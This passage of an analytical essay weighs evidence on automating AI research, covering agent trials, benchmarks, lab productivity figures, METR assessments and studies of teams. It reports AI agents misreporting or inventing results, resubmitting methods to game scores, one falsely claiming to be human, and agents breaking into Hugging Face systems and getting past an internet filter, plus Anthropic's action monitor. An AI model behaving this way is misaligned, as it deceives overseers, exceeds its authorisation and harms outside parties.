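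The other question was whether researchers could measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the internal numbers set in training. Reviewer David Africa gave the resulting paper 2 out of 6. The agent had picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason. It trained the model on text typical of each trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so the training itself could have inflated the result. It barely justified its small training sets. According to the paper itself, changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique in a fair comparison, which left Africa unsure what problem the new approach solved. He also found the writing so hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done.

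Kirgis and colleagues trace much of this to early decisions. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers later raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but neither started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

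Most of these failures came from poor judgement. Some happened because the agents lost track of context over several days and stopped following instructions about exploration time and paper length. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have ruled them out. Hand-offs caused less trouble, because the agent in charge caught all five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results.

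Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software. This agent found a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as the paper discloses, and Newman is a co-author. But the reviewers' objections are specific enough that bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections. It is less clear that labs depend on this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier progress comes from working on open-ended questions and how much from improving a known score.

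Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents, also using Claude Opus 4.8, on ten AI safety problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing ways to train a small model.

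The agents' best methods reduced all ten problems. For each one, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods didn't eliminate the problems, though. In a set of follow-up runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 17% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

People had made many of the important research decisions beforehand. They chose the ten problems and narrowed each to a specific behaviour. They also chose and validated the three to five tests behind each score, the formula for combining them, the model to train, and the checks that a method hadn't damaged the model's other abilities. They limited each training run to about 30 minutes on one chip, which let the agents learn from many attempts. They built the system that checked the agents' code, scored their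 methods and ranked the results.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The 30 proposals covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs about $960 plus chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost the study $1,200.

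A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. None of them became a reported result.

In a follow-up run, Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the agents could read one another's results. The agents then closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 23.3% when they had the forum. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. But it suggests that a shared record, which people had designed in this case, can add something that no individual agent has, and so it bears on critics' claims about what organisations contribute.

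In another test, closer to a lab's own work, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 could change only the data, and the audit covered only the same ten problems.

In an earlier project described by Anthropic, people again chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost to weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

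The agents in the NeurIPS trial and Chen's main experiments ran on the same model for days at a time, so the difference in their results probably comes mostly from their tasks. An agent can quickly see from a leaderboard that another approach is better, and on two of the problems, Chen's agents switched training methods when a different one scored higher. The NeurIPS agents received written criticism and had to decide for themselves how serious it was.

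*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe can't be scored reliably, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor AI notices. In the NeurIPS trial, AI reviewers did notice many of the agents' errors, but the agents didn't respond to them adequately.

### Freelance jobs

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on paid work from many professions. Their benchmark contains 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

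When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 before evaluators had finished testing it, but its score would still be 14.6% if it had failed every remaining project.

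The improvement came from changes in the testing as well as from better models. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that in the newer tests a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models had a limit of $50.

Many of the reported failures seem to come from a lack of skill, especially with specialist software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture while its 3D model remained flawed. An AI judge tested on the benchmark gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did. To catch a fake like this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes the same software skills that the agents lack.

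An AI lab has little need for 3D drawings, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't mean that an agent would be bad at training models. The benchmark also excludes projects that require direct contact with the client, so the agent is given a written description of what the client wants and doesn't have to work it out.

### A simulated company and a real shop

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated small software company. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on that benchmark, the simulation has chat, file, code and project-management systems filled with data in advance. Language models play the other employees, and an agent may have to talk to them to finish a task. A script checks the work at several points and gives partial credit.

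The best agent completed 30% of the tasks alone, including many of the simpler ones, but it couldn't do the long and difficult ones. This result is more than a year older than the models in the 2026 trials, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now. An overall completion rate also doesn't show whether an agent failed because it couldn't write the code or because it never asked the right colleague. Each agent joins a company with existing records, systems and staff, much as Aschenbrenner imagined for the drop-in remote worker, so a high score would show that AI can fit into such a company but not that it could run one.

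Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small but real business, an automated shop in the company's San Francisco office, for about a month. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The AI shopkeeper, called Claudius, lost money. Anthropic later recalled that employees had talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Giving in to customers who wanted a bargain was a bigger weakness for Claudius than arithmetic, which it could presumably do.

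For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set business goals and approve Claudius's plans. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half and the shop became profitable, though the agents also had trouble with authority among themselves. Because Anthropic changed the model and the management together, the trial can't separate their effects. People at Andon Labs also handled logistics. The trial still tests whether an AI manager can control an AI worker while they run a business, whereas each lead agent in the NeurIPS trial supervised its helpers only within a single research project.

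### Whether results worsen as the unit grows

AI is superhuman at speeding up training code, but it failed to produce a publishable paper, completes about a sixth of freelance projects, and needed a second attempt to run a shop at a profit. Results seem to get worse as the trials include more of an organisation, but the trials used different models and measured different things, so they don't show how much performance falls as scope increases, or even that scope is the cause.

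Other results suggest that size matters less than whether the agents can check their progress. Chen's agents succeeded at projects lasting days because people had given them a reliable score. 新智元 reports that the Remote Labor Index doesn't show the usual pattern in coding, where AI does worse on tasks that take people longer. A lot of a lab's work, such as deciding what to study next or whether a model is safe to release, has no reliable score. Larger units tend to contain more of this work, which would make them harder to automate even if agents handed work to each other perfectly.

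The failed research papers support the critics less than they may seem to, because knowing when to abandon an approach is part of research taste. AI's weakness at this may delay the superhuman researcher, but it does not show that automating a lab would require anything more. The forum and shop trials bear more directly on the critics' objection because they involve records and authority that belong to a group, but both are far too small to settle it.

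Four of the trials have both an earlier and a later result.

| Trial | Earlier result | Later result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training code | 3 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) | Nothing reported; same test for each model |
| METR's original developers | Tasks took 19% longer with AI (early 2025) | 18% less time (from August 2025) | Lower pay; only ten of the developers; tasks held back |
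| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) | 16.1% (mid-2026) | A second agent as critic; different spending limits |
| Project Vend | Lost money (2025) | Became profitable (second phase) | An AI manager and other adjustments |

AI improved in all four trials, and its gains on freelance projects and in the shop are evidence against any fixed limit on what it can do beyond single tasks. But AI is also improving quickly on single tasks, so these gains don't show that its performance on larger units of work is catching up.

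The open-ended research trial has no comparable earlier result, but there is some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had led a session with Claude in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the AI's suggestion as better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% result doesn't mean that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Each moment also tests only one next step, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS trial failed by sticking with a poor approach for days.

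## What AI labs and software companies have measured

Trials show how an agent handles a problem somebody has set. AI labs and software companies also keep records of everyday work, in which people choose what to do and the organisation has to use the results. Anthropic has published figures ranging from lines of code to how fast its models improve, so readers can compare a gain in one activity with the gain in the lab's final output.

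### Code and staff surveys

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and the remainder includes automatically generated files.

The number of lines of code each contributor merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

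In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

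Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the October answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls and because an individual's gain is not a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) says in notes on its own survey of AI use that respondents have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. In that survey, METR asks about speed and value separately. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a day has worked much faster, but has gained little if the chart wasn't worth a day's work.

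In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff said that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. To try to exclude such tasks, the March poll asked only about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

### The pace of the whole lab

Anthropic also estimates how much AI speeds up its overall progress, and reports the result in the system cards it publishes with new models. In the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, it put the speedup from AI "well short of" a sustained doubling. It wrote that the gains were concentrated in carrying out engineering work rather than in research judgement.

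The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling. Its estimate was at least 1.5 times the earlier pace, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the newest estimate, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

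| Unit | Measure | Date | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activity | Lines of code merged per contributor | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| One person | Researchers' estimates of their own output | March 2026 | 4 |
| One person | The same, from informal polls | October 2026 | 12 |
| The lab | Mythos Preview system card | April 2026 | Well short of 2 |
| The lab | Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
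| The lab | METR's assessment | October 2026 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

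The figure also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. METR included several, which is why its figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain, and it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

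Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish says explaining what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

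Treating a doubling as a sharp line between these estimates makes little sense. Anthropic put the speedup from AI below a factor of two in its public risk report of August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

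METR's figure also differs from AI 2027's progress multiplier because benchmark scores rise with training compute as well as with better software. Suppose growth in compute supplied half of the earlier progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, and has kept the same pace. For the overall pace to double, software must then be improving three times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, software is improving about 2.1 times as fast as it would without the added AI help. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 converts to 1.4 to 2.8. These illustrative conversions suggest that Anthropic's multiplier in October 2026 was well above 1 but well short of the 5 that AI 2027 gives for the superhuman coder.

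### From eight times the code to less than twice the pace

In a July 2026 note, Kwa explains how contributors could merge eight times as much code while the lab's progress did not quite double. The estimate is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

He assumes that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's uplift is the growth in code raised to the power of the share of time spent coding. Eight times as much code therefore gives an uplift of 2.83, the square root of 8, which is equivalent to every researcher working 2.83 times as fast at everything. Research also needs chips, and Greenblatt's rule gives labour a weight of 0.55. Under that rule, the lab's R&D goes about 1.77 times as fast (2.83 to the power of 0.55). Doubling the speed of R&D would take an uplift of 3.52.

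If coding remained the only source of uplift, that would take about 12 times as much code as before AI. Anthropic may not be far from this, as Kwa notes that its code output would have passed 10 times the pre-AI level by the end of June if the trend continued.

The 1.77 figure does not include growth in compute, which he says is tripling each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years and researcher uplift reached 3.52, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI alone would only double its speed.

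Kwa assumed that coding takes up 50% of researchers' time after asking people what they found reasonable, and he is very unsure of the figure. If the share were 30%, the same eightfold growth in code would give an uplift of 1.9 and make R&D 1.4 times as fast. At 70%, the uplift would be 4.3 and R&D would be 2.2 times as fast.

Using the constant-elasticity formula from the earlier calculations for a whole lab, Kwa finds that how easily code can replace other research work matters much less than one might expect.

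| Elasticity between code and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers have little use for extra code and would move most of their time to other work. For them to have still written eight times as much code, AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which also frees a lot of time for other work. With an elasticity of 2, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend most of the day coding, and a 4.8-fold increase in productivity per hour is enough to explain the same output. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases because the larger speedup applies to less valuable work.

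The match is partly luck, because for small changes around an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel when code output has grown about 7.4 times, which is close to 8. If output had grown threefold, the result of Kwa's formula would depend more on the elasticity.

### Whether the code disproves a strict bottleneck

Kwa also argues that the eightfold growth rules out strict complementarity between coding and the rest of a researcher's job, in which each unit of research needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, even instantaneous coding could at most double the output of a researcher who used to spend half the day on it. They would then need at most twice as much code, but contributors merged eight times as much.

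He thinks the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would imply that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast and that Anthropic's contributors spend less than 17% of their time coding. He finds both implausible.

This argument depends on researchers writing more code only when it is worth their time. They may instead write more because it has become easy or fun. In that case the eightfold growth would not rule out a strict bottleneck, because researchers could be filling spare hours with code that adds nothing. Kwa lists irrational use of time among the plausible ways his estimate could be too high.

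AI may also use more lines of code to do the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa uses a middle value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, to reduce the eightfold growth to about 4.4-fold. He then applies this adjustment in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets a researcher uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. By Greenblatt's rule, R&D would then be about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

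He doubts that verbosity can explain much more than that. AI already wrote most of the code when output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level, and the models that raised it to 8 times don't seem much wordier.

Low-value code is harder to adjust for. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people have used AI to map all the dependencies in a project or to redo a whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Nobody would have written this code by hand. He sets a low minimum for its value by arguing that AI speeds up most people less than 25 times on such tasks, so an hour of this work by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour of ordinary coding.

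Allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift is about 2.5, which would make R&D about 1.7 times as fast. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepts that a twofold uplift for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real growth in code is closer to 2.5 times. The simplest version of Kwa's model would then give a researcher uplift of 1.6 and a lab speedup of about 1.3.

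Rush also questions whom the figures cover. Anthropic counts anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average depends on how many people from outside research have started or stopped writing code. It also counts product engineers, whose code may contribute nothing to the next model.

METR's later assessment fits Kwa's estimate better than Rush's, but it can't show which is right, because models, the tools around them and code output all changed between June and October, and METR's range still includes a total speedup of 1.3.

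### Work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of R&D work at each level of automation. The levels come from a scale developed by Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, it collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no person involved.

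Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic builds the index from Slack messages and other internal records and uses its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate the part Claude played, or miss what a researcher decided in conversation. A constant bias would affect the index's level more than its trend, but the bias could change as staff leave more of the record-keeping to Claude.

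Even if the ratings are right, the index is hard to convert into a speedup. If the 26% were a share of working time, and that work no longer took people any time, the remaining 74% would limit the lab to 1.35 times its previous speed. METR's estimate is higher, so if both measures are roughly correct, much of the gain must come from work that people and AI do together. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that R&D advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions.

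A lab can speed up a good deal without coming close to whole-lab automation, which matters for how people use automation milestones as warnings. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. By October, METR thought the pace had about doubled, though Claude did not run any measured area of Anthropic's R&D without people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

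Claude can take over a well-chosen task without being able to improve on the choice. In May 2026, it succeeded without needing corrections in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude model, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also took 127 moments at which a researcher had already made a strong next move and asked its models for a better one. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

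### OpenAI's automated intern

OpenAI reports its progress in automating research in terms of job roles. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

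Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, so "intern" is a fitting name for them. The agents' success rate therefore doesn't show how much of a supervisor's time they save. A supervisor might spend a minute supplying a missing password or an afternoon dealing with an agent that has misunderstood the experiment.

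OpenAI's figure also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 76%. Anthropic's judge counted a session as successful only if the agent needed no corrections, while OpenAI's successes include tasks where people had to step in. The companies also chose different tasks.

### Releases and downloads

Software companies have a clearer final product than AI labs do. A new version either reaches users or it doesn't.

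In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests from 802 developers had risen to 2.09 times the baseline. That is a large gain, but someone still has to review and merge each request and include it in a version that customers can use.

In findings reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase.

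If the steps in a release had to happen in sequence and AI sped up only the coding, Amdahl's law implies that about 64% of the original time would have to be spent on work other than coding to produce this result. This illustrative calculation uses the highest figure for the increase in coding. A smaller increase would leave a smaller gap to explain.

The pattern at Anthropic is similar. The amount of code grew eightfold, or three doublings, while the pace of model improvement roughly doubled. In the software figures, coding activity went through about one and a half doublings, while releases went through less than half of one. In both cases, most of the gain in coding did not carry through to the final product, though neither comparison shows what would have happened with different amounts of AI.

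### Why the gains shrink

A shortage of chips can explain part of the loss at an AI lab. In Kwa's calculation, the gain falls from 8 to 2.83 because half of a researcher's job isn't coding, and from 2.83 to 1.77 because research depends on compute. The calculation attributes none of the loss to slow hand-offs or approvals. However, the second step uses a labour weight of 0.55, which is an estimate and could include losses from poor coordination.

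Compute is a much weaker explanation for Demirer, Musolff and Yang's result, because developers can release an ordinary app without waiting for a training run. The gap between coding and releases in that study must come mostly from work other than coding, how companies use the tools, or the value of the code.

The flat downloads suggest that the additional releases had little value. If they had been as useful as earlier releases, some should have attracted more users. But people have limited time for software, and when every developer releases more, their products compete for that time. Downloads would then stay flat even if the software had improved.

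Work can also be valuable without helping to develop the next model. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, which customers' programs use to access the company's models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Fewer errors benefit customers but may hardly change the pace of AI progress, so a forecaster who counted those four years as research would overestimate the speedup in AI progress.

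Slow adoption probably explains more of the gap between code and final output outside the labs than inside them. At Anthropic, AI already collaborates on or leads over 90% of R&D work, so few researchers there can still be waiting to try it. A company may still be slow to change its meetings, teams and rules after everyone has the tools. If so, the gap should narrow as the company reorganises, even if the models stay the same.

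Anthropic's account of its own operations provides the most direct evidence for interlocking work. As staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. Employees also came up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law and suggests that finding and removing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

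Anthropic now uses Claude to review proposed changes before they join its codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. That would relieve human reviewers of some work, but people or other tools would still need to find the rest.

Anthropic monitors its agents in a similar way. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed activity afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. People would have been far too slow to approve every action at that scale, so this step no longer runs at human speed. The critics are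 right that review is part of the lab's output, but the lab has so far automated some of it.

METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this because it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of those bottlenecks. The list includes only technical inputs and leaves out a company's willingness to let its models keep working.

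### When safety review set the pace

In August and September 2026, OpenAI stopped work that it had the researchers and chips to continue. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training because it had found that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The August pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for the models OpenAI was preparing to deploy. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

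Another incident followed on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards.

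On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

More research labour would not have shortened these delays unless it went into safeguards. AI can help to build and test safeguards, so a better model might shorten a safety pause, but the models most able to help were the ones OpenAI had stopped using with tools. A lab with human researchers keeps all its staff when it stops a training run, but in a lab that depends on AI researchers, a pause of this kind takes away much of the workforce as well as halting the training of the next model.

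The faster a lab works, the more progress it also loses in a pause. A two-week pause loses as much progress as the lab used to make in four weeks if it now works twice as fast, or in almost a year if it works 25 times as fast. In the illustrative lab that needs 17.6 days for a cycle that once took 200, a two-week pause would lengthen the cycle by about 80%.

The pauses don't all affect takeoff equally. Shelving a public release delays customers' access, but a lab can still use the model internally to develop its successor. Pausing tool use has a more direct effect, because agents can't write code or run experiments without tools. OpenAI paused tool use because its agents had gone beyond what it allowed them to do. That pause reflects a weakness in the AI as a worker as well as company policy, since a less cautious lab might have carried on.

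## Studies of people, teams and factories

An AI lab's records rarely show how much of the work is due to an employee and how much to the lab around them, because people, tools and procedures all change together. Other organisations sometimes allow a cleaner comparison. Surgeons operate at several hospitals in the same year, star analysts move between banks, and scientists die suddenly in mid-career. Researchers can then see how the work changes when a person works somewhere else or is no longer there.

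### A ship's navigation team

The best-known study of distributed cognition is *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), in which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a team on a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position near land. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks through telescopic instruments and read off the bearings. They passed the numbers by telephone to a third, who wrote them in a log. A fourth drew each bearing as a line on a chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. The team repeated this every few minutes.

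The sailors at the instruments didn't need to see the chart, and the sailor at the chart didn't need to see the landmarks. The chart contained the work of surveyors who had never been aboard. Hutchins concluded that the people, instruments and procedures computed the position together. When the ship's main compass failed on the way into harbour, the team had to make extra corrections by hand and settled into a new way of sharing the arithmetic that none of them had planned.

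The ability to navigate the ship belonged to the whole team, so testing the best of the four sailors would not have shown how well the team could navigate. Critics make the same point about coders and researchers. But a machine could still replace the team without imitating it. A satellite receiver now gives a ship its position without any person or machine doing any of the four jobs.

### People who work elsewhere

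Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who divide their time between hospitals. An earlier version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. Most of the surgeons were contractors, while the nurses and technicians around them worked for a single hospital. The study measured performance by how many patients died in hospital, adjusted for how ill they were beforehand. Because a surgeon worked at several hospitals in the same year, Huckman and Pisano could compare results across hospitals without the surgeon's general experience changing much.

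Significantly fewer of a surgeon's patients died at a hospital where the surgeon operated more often. Operating more often at other hospitals made no significant difference. If practice improved only the surgeon's own skill, it shouldn't matter where the practice took place.

Huckman and Pisano considered two explanations. A surgeon might become familiar with the staff and equipment, and a well-practised team can operate with very little talk. Or a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients might be able to demand its best anaesthetist. The published abstract, quoted in Healthcare Economist (2009), reports preliminary evidence for familiarity.

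Few patients died after this operation anywhere. The death rate in Pennsylvania was 3.9% in 1990 and 2.4% in 2000. Surgeons at an unfamiliar hospital therefore lost part of an advantage that was already small in absolute terms, but kept most of their ability to do the operation.

Performance can fall further when more of a worker's surroundings change. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star security analysts, who research companies for investors, as they changed employers. An earlier version, Groysberg and Nanda (2004), used data on investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The stars' performance fell as soon as they moved and stayed lower for at least five years. The decline was largest for those who moved alone or to a weaker firm, and lasted two years for those who moved between equally capable firms. Analysts who brought colleagues along or joined a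 stronger firm had no significant decline.

These analysts weren't assigned to their new jobs at random. Banks may hire stars at their peak, and people at their peak tend to do worse afterwards wherever they work. That alone wouldn't explain why bringing colleagues made a difference, but analysts who can persuade a team to follow them may differ from the rest in other ways.

In some cases the team matters more than the company. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Bankruptcy broke up teams, and inventors who had depended on a team then produced fewer and less influential patents. But inventors who had worked together often moved to a new company together, and those who did became more productive, even without their old company's management and procedures.

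The balance also varies by occupation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* gives hair stylists and restaurant chefs as examples of people who can take their expertise and customers with them. A researcher whose experiments depend on a lab's private code and chips is probably more like the surgeon.

### Colleagues who die

Studies of deaths partly avoid the problem that people choose when to leave. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. An earlier version of the paper reports that they had an average of 47 co-authors each on the faculties of American medical schools. The study compared each co-author with a similar scientist whose star collaborator had not died.

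The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. According to MIT News, the effect took several years to appear. The closest and most recent collaborators differed little from other co-authors, and the difference was not statistically significant, which is evidence against the idea that the star had mainly supplied a missing skill on current projects. Co-authors whose star had good connections to the main government funder also fared no worse than others. Those who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost the most. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that these scientists had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas".

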